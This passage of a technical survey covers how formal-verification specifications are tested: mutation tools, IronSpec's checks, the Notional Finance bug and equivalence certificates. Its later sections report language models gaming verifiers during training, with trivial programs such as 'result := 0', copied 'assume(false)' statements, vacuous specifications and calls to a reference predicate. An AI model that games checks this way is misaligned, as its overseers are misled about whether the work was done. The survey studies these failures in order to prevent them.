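Fonseca and colleagues then automated the search. Their tool disables code at random places in a function by fixing the value of part of a condition, blocking an update to a data structure, or commenting out a statement. On three IronFleet functions, it needed averages of 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts to find changes that removed duplicate detection but still passed verification. IronFleet describes its protocol in one layer and implements it in another, so a deletion in one layer passes verification only if there is a matching deletion in the other. The developer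 also had to tell the tool which functions to alter, and a developer who doesn't yet suspect a gap may not know which to choose.

### Thirty-two faulty wallets

A specification's author can run a smaller version of this test by hand. Bugrara (2019), in *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification*, verified SimpleMultiSig, a wallet contract on the Ethereum blockchain. The wallet carries out a transaction only if enough of its owners have signed it. Bugrara fixed the number of signatures at three to make the proof easier and wrote a specification of seven rules. One rule requires the contract to reject a transaction if the first signature is invalid. The prover verified each of the seven rules in less than 50 minutes.

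Bugrara didn't fully trust the prover, which was large and complicated, or the specification, which was long and in an unfamiliar language. To test both, Bugrara wrote thirty-two faulty versions of the contract and reports checking that the prover failed to prove that any of them met the specification.

In one faulty version, the wallet makes the owners' call twice, so a payment could go out twice. The prover ended in an error on two of the seven rules. Another version no longer requires the three signatures to come from different owners, which would let one owner sign three times. On that version, the prover ended in an error on five rules and ran out of time on a sixth.

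A third version replaces a constant with zero in the data that the owners sign. Six rules timed out and none ended in an error. Bugrara stopped each attempt after three hours and counted it as a failure, assuming that any proof would have appeared by then. That is plausible, since the correct contract took under an hour, but a timeout doesn't show whether the specification excludes the faulty program or the prover just couldn't handle it.

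The thirty-two versions are also little help in finding what the seven rules leave out. When one person writes both the specification and the faulty programs, the faults are likely to be ones that person already had in mind. Bugrara lists several omissions, including the constructor, which records the owners when someone installs the contract, so a constructor that recorded the wrong owners would meet all seven.

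### The Notional Finance vulnerability

In these examples the specification was weak, but nobody found errors in the working code. In January 2022, both the specification and the code failed in a financial contract that people were using.

Notional Finance lets users lend and borrow cryptocurrency at fixed rates. Borrowers must put up collateral, and free collateral is the part still available to support new loans. According to Immunefi's *Notional Double Counting Free Collateral Bugfix Review*, Notional's contract counted free collateral twice for accounts that stored their holdings in a particular format, so a borrower could take out far more than the collateral justified. The researcher who reported the bug on 7 January showed on a local copy of the blockchain that an attacker could drain all 26.2 million DAI from the market for that currency.

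Three independent firms had audited the Notional Finance code containing the vulnerability, and formal verification had included a check designed to detect it. Notional Finance's *Critical bug payout report* attributes the failure to human error in constructing the check, which didn't work as intended. The company paid a bounty of $1 million plus 100,000 of its own tokens.

*IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on testing specifications, describes the fault more exactly and calls it a double-spending vulnerability. Part of the specification was vacuous, which made the whole specification too weak, so the proof would pass even with a buggy implementation. Reading the check did not expose the problem, but planting a fault in the collateral calculation and running the check again probably would have.

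### Using the tests as a referee

When a tool generates hundreds of altered programs, someone has to decide which ones matter among those that still satisfy the specification. *Finding Specification Blind Spots via Fuzz Testing*, by Ji and Xu, describes FAST, a tool that uses the project's own tests to help decide. Ji and Xu reason that different people usually write the program, the specification and the tests from the same requirements, so they are unlikely to all forget the same thing.

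One small example is a function that adds 1 to every element of a list. The specification requires each element of the result to be one more than the corresponding element of the input. A mutant that also drops the last element still verifies, because the specification covers only the elements that remain. But the mutant fails an ordinary test that expects [1,2,3] from [0,1,2], because the test also checks the list's length, which the specification leaves unconstrained.

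FAST makes a small change to the program, such as replacing `+` with `-`, swapping the branches of a condition or altering a constant. It then verifies the changed program against the original specification and runs the tests on it.

| Mutant verifies | Mutant passes the tests | Tests exercise the change | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | – | the specification omits something the tests check |
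| yes | yes | no | there is a gap, and a person must judge it |
| yes | yes | yes | the tests allow the gap too, so it is probably intended |
| no | yes | – | the tests may be incomplete |
| no | no | – | nothing to report |

Ji and Xu first applied FAST to the Diem Payment Network, a set of contracts for a digital currency. FAST found 404 places to change the code, few enough that it could try them all, along with some combinations of up to three changes. Sixteen mutants, or altered versions of the code, still passed verification. Ji and Xu confirmed that 13 of them exposed real omissions in the specifications, which the project then fixed.

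The most serious gap in the specification involved the sequence number, a counter kept for each account. The contract adds 1 to it after every transaction so that nobody can submit the same signed transaction again. A mutant that added 0 instead still verified. The tests caught it because they compared the number before and after, and a new postcondition fixed the gap by requiring the new value to be the old one plus 1.

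One of the three false leads was an equivalent mutant. The original program subtracts an amount from a balance, or returns 0 if the amount is at least as large as the balance. The mutant returns 0 only if the amount is larger, but when the two are equal the subtraction gives 0 anyway. The other two false leads came from a fee calculated as the product of two numbers, both zero. Changing either number to 1 leaves the fee at zero, and neither the specification nor the tests constrain the numbers separately.

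The tests were less reliable than the small example suggests. The original tests flagged four of the 13 real omissions. Four more were flagged only after the project added a more thorough way of running its tests. The other five passed the tests and needed a person's judgement.

The second code base was s2n, Amazon's implementation of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. It has 6,772 places to change, and each verification takes tens of minutes, so testing every possible mutant was impractical. FAST instead builds on mutants that come close to passing. It keeps a mutant for further changes if the verifier reports fewer errors than for its parent, or errors of a new kind, and it prefers mutants with few remaining errors and few changes.

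This search can find mutants that a single change can't produce. One s2n function fills a block of memory with zeros after checking that the block is valid. The first change made the check reject every block, and verification failed. The second swapped the two branches, so the function accepted every block, valid or not. That version passed both verification and the tests.

After 72 hours, FAST had 348 survivors, all but 21 with one change made in a single attempt. Ji and Xu examined 22, prioritizing those that failed the tests, and judged 21 to be omissions in the specification. The s2n developers acknowledged the findings but had not fixed them when the paper appeared. Because the 22 were not a random sample, the proportion of omissions among them cannot be assumed to hold for the other 326.

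Six of those 21 mutants had passed the tests. One of them reverses a check that a pointer to the server's certificate data isn't null, so the program follows the pointer only when it is null, and crashes. Neither the tests nor the specification covered the pointer, although memory safety is one of the project's general aims.

FAST also misses some gaps because it doesn't repair proofs. If a mutation changes a loop, the original loop's invariant may no longer fit. The verifier then rejects a mutant that the specification may well allow. An attacker who writes a wrong program from scratch can also write a new invariant for it.

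### Changing the specification instead

Fonseca and colleagues, Bugrara, and Ji and Xu all change the program and keep the specification fixed. The tool from Goldweber and colleagues instead makes the specification stricter and checks whether the existing program still meets it. If it does, the difference between the two specifications describes behaviour that the original allows but the program doesn't have.

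Suppose a specification for sorting an input `a` into an output `b` says `|b| <= |a|` when it should say `|b| == |a|`. A correct sorting program still meets the stricter specification with `==`. The two specifications differ on outputs shorter than the input, so the author should check those.

The IronSpec tool makes every single-operator change of this kind. It first discards any changed postcondition that the original implies, because a program that meets the original must also meet an equivalent or weaker one. It then discards changes that make the specification vacuous and runs the full proof on the rest. Of the changes that pass, it reports only the strictest. In the sorting example, `|b| >= |a|` would also pass, but the author would see only `|b| == |a|`, which implies it.

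Ji and Xu point out that the two approaches can in principle expose the same gaps. They chose to change programs because tests can then judge the survivors. When only the specification changes, the program passes its tests exactly as before, so running them is useless. Goldweber and colleagues chose specifications because they are shorter and because a verifier can often tell whether one logical formula is weaker than another. No general method does the same for two programs, and so a person has to weed out more irrelevant mutants. (Later tools for Dafny went back to mutating the program.)

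A surviving program is already a wrong program if the change matters, and anyone can run it. When a specification survives, the author still has to work out which inputs and outputs the formula excludes and whether any of them are bad. Changing one operator can also tighten an existing clause much more easily than it can add a missing one. In one trial, Goldweber and colleagues checked a correct sorting program against 50 changed versions of a faulty sorting specification, and none of the versions survived. They attribute this to extra loop invariants in the program.

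### Sanity checks and small proofs

IronSpec has two other parts, neither of which needs a finished program or proof. The simpler one inspects the text of a specification and flags gaps in the postconditions. The flag is high-severity if no postcondition depends on any input or none restricts any output, medium if the postconditions restrict only part of the output, and low if they depend on only part of the input. This check needs no verifier and takes about 300 lines of code.

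The check gives the sorting specification a high-severity flag when it contains only clause 1, because that clause never refers to the input. Adding clause 2 removes the flag because it makes the output's length depend on the input's, but a program that returns all zeros still satisfies both clauses. The check therefore detects when a specification fails to connect the output to the input, but not when the connection is too weak to rule out wrong programs.

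Goldweber and colleagues' checker raised flags that led to five specification bugs in three verified systems. Two were in Amazon's encryption library, where the encryption and decryption methods return large records but the postconditions covered only some of the fields. The researchers wrote implementations that returned a single zero byte for every input, and the verifier accepted them. The library's real methods appeared to be correct. Four of the five bugs began with flags rated medium, each of which took up to an hour of further work.

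For that further work they use spec-testing proofs, which resemble unit tests but test the specification. The tester writes down a particular input and output and asks the verifier to prove that the specification accepts or rejects the pair. For example, a tester checking a specification with only clause 1 would expect it to reject the output [42, 500] for the input [42, 1, 500], but the verifier can't prove that it does. This failure might only mean that the verifier needs more hints, so the tester next asks it to prove that the specification accepts the pair. That proof succeeds, which confirms that the specification has a bug.

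Goldweber and colleagues wrote 70 such proofs in a trial on small specifications with planted faults. Together, the proofs detected every planted fault, though 21 of the 70 needed extra proof hints, averaging 1.7 lines. Individual proofs varied a good deal. Of the 21 proofs written for sorting, two were so easy to satisfy that they caught none of ten faulty versions.

The most complicated problem found with this method was in QBFT, a protocol that lets computers on an Ethereum-style network agree on the next block of transactions even if some of them are malicious. The specification used to verify QBFT had to describe what a malicious computer can do. In principle, it can do anything except break the cryptography, so it can't forge another computer's signature. QBFT uses signatures called commit seals to show that a computer has agreed to a block.

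Goldweber and colleagues wrote a proof in which a malicious computer receives a proposal containing commit seals and copies them into a message announcing a new block. A real attacker could do this, but the specification ruled it out. When they changed the specification to allow it, the safety proof for the whole system failed, and they built an example in which the system became unsafe.

The example worked because of a second mistake. The specification let a malicious computer forge honest computers' commit seals by proposing a block with seals it had never received. The forged seals did no harm as long as the attacker couldn't copy seals out of a proposal, so the two mistakes had hidden each other. A third mistake was the loose specification of a function for creating new blocks, which let even an honest computer propose a block with a full set of seals already attached. Somebody who corrected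 only the first mistake would have seen a previously working proof fail, and might reasonably have blamed the correction.

### Yield, false alarms and effort

Goldweber and colleagues report finding ten specification bugs in six verified systems. The sanity checker led them to five, spec-testing proofs to three, and changed specifications to two. The systems' developers confirmed all ten. One bug, which was already known, was in daisy-nfsd, a verified file server whose specification for two operations allowed an implementation that always returns an error.

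They report 61 surviving specification changes, of which they consider 13 to be false alarms. Thirty-six of the 61 came from small examples with deliberate faults. The other 25 came from real software, namely QBFT, daisy-nfsd and a third system for Ethereum called DVT. These 25 included all 13 false alarms, three changes that pointed to parts of the QBFT specification that nothing used, and nine that led to the two bugs.

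Eleven of the false alarms came from QBFT's description of the malicious computer. A proof that holds against a strong attacker also holds against a weaker one, so restricting the attacker will often produce a survivor. These false alarms were still somewhat useful because they prompted Goldweber and colleagues to ask whether the description was already too restrictive.

Testing the larger systems took a lot of computing. One run of QBFT's complete proof takes about an hour, and testing the changes to a single part of its specification took 80 to 162 minutes on a cluster of 21 servers. Human effort went mostly into understanding unfamiliar systems. Goldweber and colleagues spent one to two hours on the daisy-nfsd bug, of which only minutes were computing time. Writing a full set of spec-testing proofs for QBFT or DVT took them up to several days. They also had to write the wrong programs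 that confirmed the five bugs flagged by the sanity checker by hand.

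## Language models as the source of wrong programs, 2023 to 2026

A language model can write a complete wrong program from the specification alone, a task Goldweber and colleagues had to do by hand. Researchers first used such programs to grade specifications and then to filter examples for other models. They also found that models trained to satisfy a verifier produce wrong programs without being asked.

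### Grading a postcondition by what it rejects

Endres, Fakhoury, Chakraborty and Lahiri (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, had models turn English descriptions of functions into postconditions. Each problem came with tests and a reference solution, both hidden from the model. They counted a postcondition as correct if the reference solution satisfied it on every test. The postcondition `true` is correct by that standard, so they also needed a measure of strength. They had a language model write faulty versions of the reference solution and measured how well the postcondition told them apart from the original when the tests ran. In its simplest form, this measure, which they call completeness, is a fraction:

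completeness = faulty programs rejected / faulty programs tried

Suppose a model writes eight faulty sorting programs, and the postcondition requires only that the output be sorted. If five return unsorted lists and three return sorted lists with elements missing, the postcondition rejects the first five and scores 5/8, or 0.625.

This method runs the postcondition as ordinary code, but specifications in Dafny or Verus often contain clauses about all integers, which no program can check one by one. In *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, Lahiri (2024) therefore used the verifier instead and replaced the faulty programs with faulty outputs.

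Each test supplies an input i and an expected output o. The verifier first has to prove that the postcondition Q(i, o) holds. Lahiri's tool then changes o to a different value o′, in up to five ways per test, and asks the verifier to prove Q(i, o′). This time the proof ought to fail. If T₁ is the set of all the altered pairs and T₂ contains those that the postcondition excludes, the score is

completeness = |T₂| / |T₁|

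An altered output o′ that the postcondition accepts for input i corresponds to a wrong program that returns o′ on i and the reference solution's output on every other input. FitSpec builds its mutants the same way.

GPT-4 wrote one of the specifications for a method that finds the elements two arrays share. The first clause requires every element of the result to be in both arrays, and the second forbids duplicates. For the arrays [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], the expected result is [4,5]. Suppose the five altered results are [4], [5], [6], [4,5,9] and [4,5,5]. The first clause excludes [6] and [4,5,9], and the second excludes [4,5,5]. But the specification accepts [4] and [5], because neither clause requires every shared element to appear. It therefore rejects three of the five, for a score of 0.6, the same score Lahiri reports for it. The researchers who published the specification had labelled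 it strong. Changing an implication in the first clause to "if and only if" adds the missing requirement.

The empty list satisfies both clauses for any two arrays, so a program that always returns it would verify, even though the specification scored 0.6. Lahiri's tool changes an array by dropping or inserting one element, so it can't turn [4,5] into an empty list.

The score also depends on chance. Another specification was meant to describe the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, but it required only that the result be at least that large. Lahiri's tool alters an integer by adding or subtracting a random amount between 1 and 10. The specification accepts every increase and rejects every decrease, so its score depends on how many of the changes happen to be increases.

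By publication, Lahiri had managed to apply the tool to 64 of 153 specifications. With a few exceptions, those that people had labelled strong scored above 0.66 and those labelled weak scored below it. A failed proof doesn't strictly show that the postcondition excludes an output, because the verifier may have failed to find a proof that exists. Lahiri argues that this is unlikely here, since the verifier has just proved the same postcondition for the expected output and the two tasks differ in only one value. The first check, on the expected outputs, also exposed mistakes in the tests, including one that gave the cube of 5 as 25.

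### Prompting for trivial solutions

Both scores require tests, but Aggarwal and colleagues wanted to judge specifications without any. They used Llama 3.1 70B to translate 562 Dafny programs into Verus, and the model wrote the specification as well as the code and the proof.

The model wrote 256 translations of each program. If none verified, the system searched for repairs using the verifier's error messages. Every verified translation then had to pass three filters. The first searched the text for known loopholes and trivial preconditions. The second was a model that compared the translation with the original. The third was the attacker described earlier, a model that looks for trivial solutions.

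The attacker wrote 32 candidate programs for each translated specification. If any verified, the system discarded the translation and added the specification and the exploit to a pool of examples. The attacker's weights never changed, but its later prompts included examples from this growing pool.

The final collection contained 247 accepted translations and 579 exploit pairs, each consisting of a specification and a program that exploits it. These numbers don't give a failure rate for specifications, because one Dafny program can have many verified translations and one specification can have several exploits. The exploit count also depends on the assumption that a short program that verifies must be wrong.

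The attacker had far fewer attempts than the translator, and its prompt described solutions much shorter than a padded sort. A specification that passes 32 such attempts has therefore been tested only against crude attacks.

The faulty translation with the postcondition r = n(n+1)/2 is among the published samples, so it presumably passed all three filters, including the comparison model that should have rejected it.

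### The run without filters

Aggarwal and colleagues also ran the system on 100 programs with the filters removed. At first, only one translation contained `assume(false)`. Because it verified, it was added to the pool of examples for later translations, and the model began to copy the statement, soon using it in every program. The number of verified translations kept growing, but the number of correct ones levelled off. After the researchers dealt with this statement, the system found other ways to pass verification without a correct translation, including trivial specifications.

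The trick spread through the examples in the prompt, without any training. A system that reuses its own verified programs as examples needs to check the specification before adding a program to the pool, because one bad example can lead to many more.

This experiment removed all three filters together, so it doesn't measure what the attacker contributes. That would require removing only the attacker. An attacker might not have helped at all, because the main problem was `assume(false)`, a loophole rather than a gap in the specification.

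### Exploits that nobody asked for

The attacker in that system had instructions to find trivial solutions, but a model can also arrive at them without instructions during reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. If the score comes from a verifier, a trivial implementation that passes verification gets the same score as a correct program.

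For an MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Dafny programs. The specifications came from the part of Bursuc and colleagues' benchmark based on APPS, a collection of programming problems. Tan used 618 specifications for training and kept 265 for evaluation. A program earned 1 point if it verified and 0.1 if it compiled but didn't verify. It earned nothing if it altered the precondition or postcondition, used `assume false` or switched off verification. These rules blocked the known loopholes but didn't address gaps in the specifications.

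The small model's average score on the evaluation problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581. The final score includes partial credit, so the share of programs that verified must have been between about 53% and 58%. Tan read the saved outputs for five of the problems and found that programs that verified were often very short, and that as training went on the model settled on nearly the same text each time.

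The postcondition for Cowbell Packing, one of the five problems, required only that the result be non-negative. The model wrote `result := 0`, which verified. The ladder specification had the same gap, but nobody had asked the model to look for the one in Cowbell Packing.

The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, makes this outcome easy to understand. For each problem, the model writes eight programs, and the method compares each program's score rᵢ with the rest of the group:

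Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes a program more likely if its Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose one of the eight programs returns zero and scores 1, while the other seven attempt the real algorithm, compile, and fail to verify, so each scores 0.1. The mean is 0.2125 and the standard deviation is about 0.298. The program that returns zero has an Aᵢ of about +2.65, and each of the others has about −0.38. Training therefore makes the model more likely to return zero and less likely to attempt the algorithm.

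A correct algorithm with a complete proof would also score 1, but it is much harder to write, so the model will rarely produce one by chance. Once all eight programs return zero, their scores are equal and the problem no longer affects training. By then, though, training has already reinforced looking for constants, and the model may try them on other problems.

Tan examined outputs for only five problems, so the thesis can't show how much of the 0.581 was due to weak specifications. It does show that a model can find and converge on programs that exploit weak specifications, even when the obvious forms of cheating receive no reward.

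To clean the data, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the benchmark for difficulty, faithfulness to the English description, and how much of the solution the specification gave away. The filter kept 1,149 tasks, including only 196 of the 677 APPS problems. In a new training run on the filtered tasks, the evaluation score peaked at 0.247 and then fell to 0.097.

The gap between 0.581 and 0.247 doesn't measure exploitation, because the filter also removed easy problems, and the new run included tasks from other sources and used a different output format. The ratings are a language model's judgements. Unlike a successful attack, a low rating doesn't come with a wrong program that the specification's author can run.

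In a later experiment, Tan trained a larger model that had up to four attempts at each problem, using the verifier's error messages after each failure. By the end of training, it solved 31.1% of the evaluation problems. The thesis compares this with 9.7% for the earlier run on filtered data, but that figure is the 0.097 score of a smaller model that had one attempt and could earn partial credit. Some of the increase may therefore have come from the larger model or the extra attempts.

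### Specifications that contain the answer

Another of the five problems, Farm-area, is to compute the area of farmland left after some paths are removed. Its specification defines a helper function, `RemainingFarmArea`, that computes ab − a − b + 1, and the postcondition requires the result to equal the helper's value. The model's program just called the helper and returned its value.

Tan counts both this and the constant zero as specification hacking, but the two cases differ. The Farm-area specification is strong because it allows exactly one output for each input. If the formula is right, the program is right too, and it serves a person who just wants the area. The leak is a problem for training and benchmarks because the model earns full marks without working anything out.

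A text search for calls to the helper can find this kind of leak, but an attacker can't, because there is no wrong program to find. In Dafny, an author can also mark the helper as `ghost`, which stops the running program from calling it but keeps it available to the specification. A leak becomes dangerous if the formula is wrong, because the program then copies the error and still verifies.

Copying matters even more when agreement between two models is supposed to be evidence. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, Maji (2026) had two models independently read the eligibility rules for clinical trials. One model, the specifier, turned its reading into a Dafny predicate called `MatchSpec`. The other wrote a method from its own reading, and the verifier checked whether the method always gave the same answer as the predicate. The second model knew the predicate's name and inputs, but not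 its thresholds.

An earlier version of the experiment had given both models the same list of facts from each document, which left little room for disagreement, and verification succeeded at the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents. When both models worked from the original text instead, they agreed on only 59.3% of the documents that Maji could evaluate, even though the same model, GPT-4.1-mini, filled both roles.

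Maji also checked every apparent agreement, across four pairings of models, for methods that called `MatchSpec` directly, and found one. It came from a pairing with the weaker GPT-4.1-nano as implementer. A comment in the method noted that the text set no numeric limits on age or body-mass index. On that reading, the method should have accepted everyone, but it returned whatever `MatchSpec` returned, so it verified without using the second reading. Removing this case lowered agreement for that pairing from 13 of 91 documents (14.3%) to 12 (13.2%).

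One case can't show how often this happens, and these models were not being trained with a reward that encouraged it. Maji's check would also miss a less direct copy. But the example shows that the shortcut needs neither a weak specification nor a loophole in the verifier. A separate check with mutants found a different failure in another pairing, where the two models had agreed on a rule that no patient could satisfy.

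### When the model writes the specification

In Tan's experiments, the model wrote a program for a fixed specification. *Re:Form* instead gave its models a finished Dafny program and had them add the specification, so the easiest way to satisfy the verifier was to write a specification that guaranteed very little.

The researchers first fine-tuned models on 3,000 examples, then trained them with reinforcement learning on another 4,500. In one version, they rewarded only correct syntax and successful verification. Models trained this way left out clauses that were hard to prove and sometimes added meaningless ones. One specification required that "abc" equal "abc". Another, for a method that rearranges arithmetic expressions, stated that every item in the output "is a number or true". That clause holds for any output, though it looks relevant because it mentions the output.

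The researchers then added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference. Let P_ref and Q_ref be the reference's precondition and postcondition, and P_new and Q_new the model's. The verifier checks two implications:

P_ref ⇒ P_new

P_ref ⇒ (Q_new ⇒ Q_ref)

The first ensures that the new specification covers every input the reference covers. The second ensures that, on those inputs, any output the new postcondition accepts also satisfies the reference. The program must still verify against the new specification, because otherwise a model could write `false` as its postcondition, since `false` implies everything.

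For each model, the table below gives the percentage of outputs that verified, followed by the percentage with a specification at least as strong as the reference.

| Model size | After fine-tuning | Reward for verification | Reward for strength added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 48.0 / 26.6 | 85.2 / 30.7 | 75.0 / 44.7 |
| 7 billion | 53.3 / 27.9 | 89.1 / 30.7 | 78.1 / 49.8 |
| 14 billion | 62.9 / 34.2 | 92.6 / 37.3 | 85.9 / 55.3 |

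When trained with the reward for verification alone, the smallest model in the table produced outputs that verified far more often, but its specifications were barely stronger overall. About 55% of its outputs verified but did not match the reference's strength, up from about 21% before reinforcement learning. The training curves also show the share of strong specifications falling as this training continued. Adding the reward for strength lowered the verification rate at every model size but produced many more strong specifications.

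The two rewards also led to different kinds of weakness. In one of the paper's examples, the program must find a princess, marked 'p', in an n × n grid. The reference specification assumes that the grid contains a 'p' and requires the returned position to hold one. The model rewarded for verification wrote a specification that requires only that both coordinates be between −1 and n − 1, so a program that always returns the same position, such as (−1, −1), satisfies it.

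The model rewarded for strength wrote two conditions: if both coordinates are −1, the grid contains no 'p', and if neither is −1, the position holds a 'p'. The researchers present this specification as strictly stronger than the reference. As printed, though, neither condition applies when exactly one coordinate is −1, so a program that returns (−1, 0) for every grid satisfies both. The second implication above should have ruled this out, so the printed example may be missing a clause. Either way, a quick test with programs that return a constant would have revealed the problem.

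Even a flawless comparison only measures a specification's strength relative to the reference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the references used in training, and no person checked them individually. If the reference for a sorting method did not require the output to contain the same elements as the input, a specification with the same omission would receive the full reward. Such omissions matter more than trivial clauses, which were rare in the sample of 115 failures mentioned earlier.

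### Why attack before training

These cases suggest testing a specification before using it as a reward. Once training begins, the average score no longer distinguishes solved problems from exploited ones. Tan's model improved on problems it had never trained on, which would normally be reassuring, but some of those problems had the same kinds of gap in their specifications. To tell whether a problem was solved or exploited, someone has to read the program or run it against another oracle.

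Attacking the specifications early also takes fairly few verifier calls. Tan estimates that the first training run called the verifier 199,662 times. Attacking each of its 618 training specifications 32 times, as Aggarwal and colleagues did, would take 19,776 calls, about a tenth as many. These counts leave out the work of generating candidate programs, which training also requires. For Cowbell Packing, the single statement `result := 0` would have been enough to expose the flaw in the specification.

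The argument also applies to deployment, even without further training. Developers often have a model write many programs and keep the first one that verifies. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts produce a degenerate implementation that satisfies a weak specification. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one such program in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. If fewer than 1% of attempts produce a correct program with a complete proof, the first program to verify will probably be degenerate.

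A training run may find exploits that a prompted attacker missed before training, since Tan's run averaged more than 300 verifier calls per training problem, about ten times the attacker's 32 attempts. It makes sense to keep checking programs during training, starting with those that are suddenly much shorter than before. If a program verifies but fails an independent test, its specification has admitted a new wrong program and should stop providing reward until somebody repairs it.

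## From surviving mutants to checkable certificates, 2025 to 2026

A mutation tool can produce many wrong programs without a language model by making small changes to a correct one. Ji and Xu's FAST worked this way, but it relied on the project's tests to pick out the surviving mutants worth reading, and verified projects often have no tests. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) describes a mutation tool for Dafny that needs only the program and its specification.

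### Forty kinds of change

A mutation operator is a rule for making one kind of change, such as replacing `<` with `<=`. Amaral and colleagues collected 147 operators from mutation tools for six languages other than Dafny. They dropped 50 that were incompatible with Dafny's syntax and seven that could only produce equivalent mutants, then merged duplicates among the remaining 90, which left 30.

They derived ten more operators from mistakes that Dafny programmers had made. They read 1,475 commits whose messages suggested a bug fix, taken from 112 public repositories, and reversed each fix to see what change would bring the bug back. One of the ten replaces one field of an object with another, so that a profit calculated as price times stock becomes price times price.

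They ran the tool on 794 Dafny programs totaling 43,178 lines. Most came from DafnyBench, a public collection, and 51 came from two industrial projects, Amazon's encryption library and a Dafny model of the Ethereum virtual machine. The tool made 118,458 mutants. The verifier rejected 76,517 and accepted 30,459. The others were not valid Dafny programs or timed out.

A program's mutation score is the number of mutants rejected divided by the number rejected or accepted. The average score was 82%, which Amaral and colleagues take as a sign that Dafny specifications detect mutants well. But almost two thirds of the survivors were in methods with no postcondition, where survivors are to be expected. The other 11,035 were too many to read, so the researchers examined the 284 survivors in 24 randomly chosen files. They found five weak specifications.

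| What the program should do | What the specification leaves out | Survivors pointing to it |
|---|---|---|
| insert a value into a search tree | the new tree contains the value | 25 |
| add up the common divisors of two numbers | the sum includes every common divisor | 27 |
| list the elements of one array that are missing from another | every such element appears | 12 |
| list the elements two arrays share | every shared element appears | 2 |
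| the same task, in another program | every shared element appears | 11 |

Four of the five specifications can be met by a trivial program that returns either an empty list or the tree unchanged. The specification for common divisors requires only that the result be larger than every common divisor, so for positive inputs a program could add the two numbers.

Other researchers had already reported three of the five. One was new. The repository for the search tree had disappeared, so there was nobody to ask about it. The tool does find real gaps, but a person took eight hours to narrow 77 useful survivors down to these five findings.

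### Survivors that show nothing

The researchers spent most of those eight hours on mutants that revealed no gap. Of the 284 survivors, 157 were equivalent mutants, and the researchers couldn't reach a conclusion about another 50. At the same rate of about 1.7 minutes per mutant, reading all 11,035 would take about 310 hours, or nearly eight working weeks. Amaral and colleagues suggest running the tool on each new component as the developer writes it, which keeps the lists short.

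No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) cites estimates that 4% to 39% of all mutants in real-world software are equivalent. Among the survivors that Amaral and colleagues read, the share was 55%. A higher share is expected among survivors because the verifier has already removed many of the mutants that behave differently. The share rises further as the specification improves. If the specification is perfect, every survivor gives the same outputs as the original on every allowed input, so every survivor is a false alarm.

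Some operators produce far more useful survivors than others. Mutants made by swapping two neighbouring statements survived 60% of the time but accounted for only 2 of the 77 useful survivors, presumably because neighbouring statements often don't depend on each other. Mutants made by replacing an expression with a fixed value survived only 23% of the time but accounted for 15 of the 77. Amaral and colleagues also report that specifications reject fewer mutants from the ten new operators than from the older ones, which they count as an advantage of the new operators. However, statement swaps make up about a third of the new operators' survivors, so part of the difference may just come from mutants that behave the same as the original program.

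A language model can do some of the sorting. Engineers at Meta used one to detect equivalent mutants of ordinary code, then checked a random sample by hand. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) reports that the right answer was obvious for a surprisingly large number of mutants. Misleading comments could still cause the model to classify an equivalent mutant as different. Classifying a different mutant as equivalent would be worse here, because it would discard a real gap.

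The number of survivors also depends on the language. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which tests whether language models can resolve real software issues with machine-checked proofs, mutated its own reference programs while keeping the specifications fixed. Only 24 of 8,637 mutants in Lean survived. A version of the benchmark in Python with contracts had about ten times as many survivors from a similar number of mutants. The Python specifications describe changeable memory through explicit permissions, which leaves more of each program's body unconstrained, whereas in Lean almost every operation affects the result. Differences in raw survival rates across languages are therefore weak evidence of who wrote the better specifications.

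### Asking for a proof that no second output exists

*VeriEquivBench* takes the opposite approach, using the verifier to prove that the specification allows only one behaviour. Its equivalence check assumes that an arbitrary output satisfies the postcondition, calls the method, and asserts that the two outputs are equal. Suppose a method should return the larger of two numbers a and b, but its postcondition requires only that the result be at least a. For inputs 1 and 5, the arbitrary output might be 7 and the method's output 5. Because the outputs can differ, the verifier rejects the assertion.

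If the proof succeeds, the specification allows only one output per input. A failed proof is harder to interpret, because a proof may exist that the verifier didn't find. In an example from Silva and colleagues, a method returns a new array containing the square of each input element. Its specification is strong, but the check fails because Dafny can't establish that the arbitrary output array existed before the method call. The usual guarantee that a call leaves other arrays unchanged therefore doesn't cover this array, so the proof can't use what the check assumed about its contents after the call. Adding one line saying that the array already existed would fix the check.

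*VeriEquivBench* tested its check on 50 expert-written specifications, and 14 failed. Two of these had broken implementations or timed out. The paper attributes the other 12 failures to ambiguous specifications, including one for a method that swaps the first and last elements of an array. The paper's fix for that one was to add a postcondition that the array's length must not change. But in Dafny an array's length can't change once it is created, so the new clause excludes no program. The original specification already allowed only one result, and the check most likely failed because of how it represents a modified array.

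In DafnySynthesis, 76% of the programs passed the check, compared with 61% in CloverBench and 43% in DafnyBench. The rest have either weak specifications or strong ones that the verifier couldn't prove, so treating them all as weak would lead to attempts to repair some specifications that have nothing wrong with them.

### Two calls to the same method

Mutation can find weak specifications but can't certify a strong one, which the equivalence check can do, though it can't identify weak ones. Silva and colleagues built DafnyCert, which first uses the equivalence check to try to prove that a specification is strong. If that fails, it uses mutation to search for evidence that the specification is weak.

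The proof uses a small piece of surrounding code called a harness, which calls the method twice on the same input. For the method that returns the larger of two numbers, a simplified harness looks like this:

```
method TwoCalls(a: int, b: int) returns (y1: int, y2: int)
  ensures y1 == y2
{
  y1 := Max(a, b);
  y2 := Max(a, b);
}
```

Dafny checks a call using only the method's specification, so it treats the two results as any two outputs that the specification allows, even though a deterministic method gives the same answer twice. If the postcondition requires only that the result be at least a, the two results could differ, and verification fails. If it also requires the result to be at least b and equal to a or b, the harness verifies.

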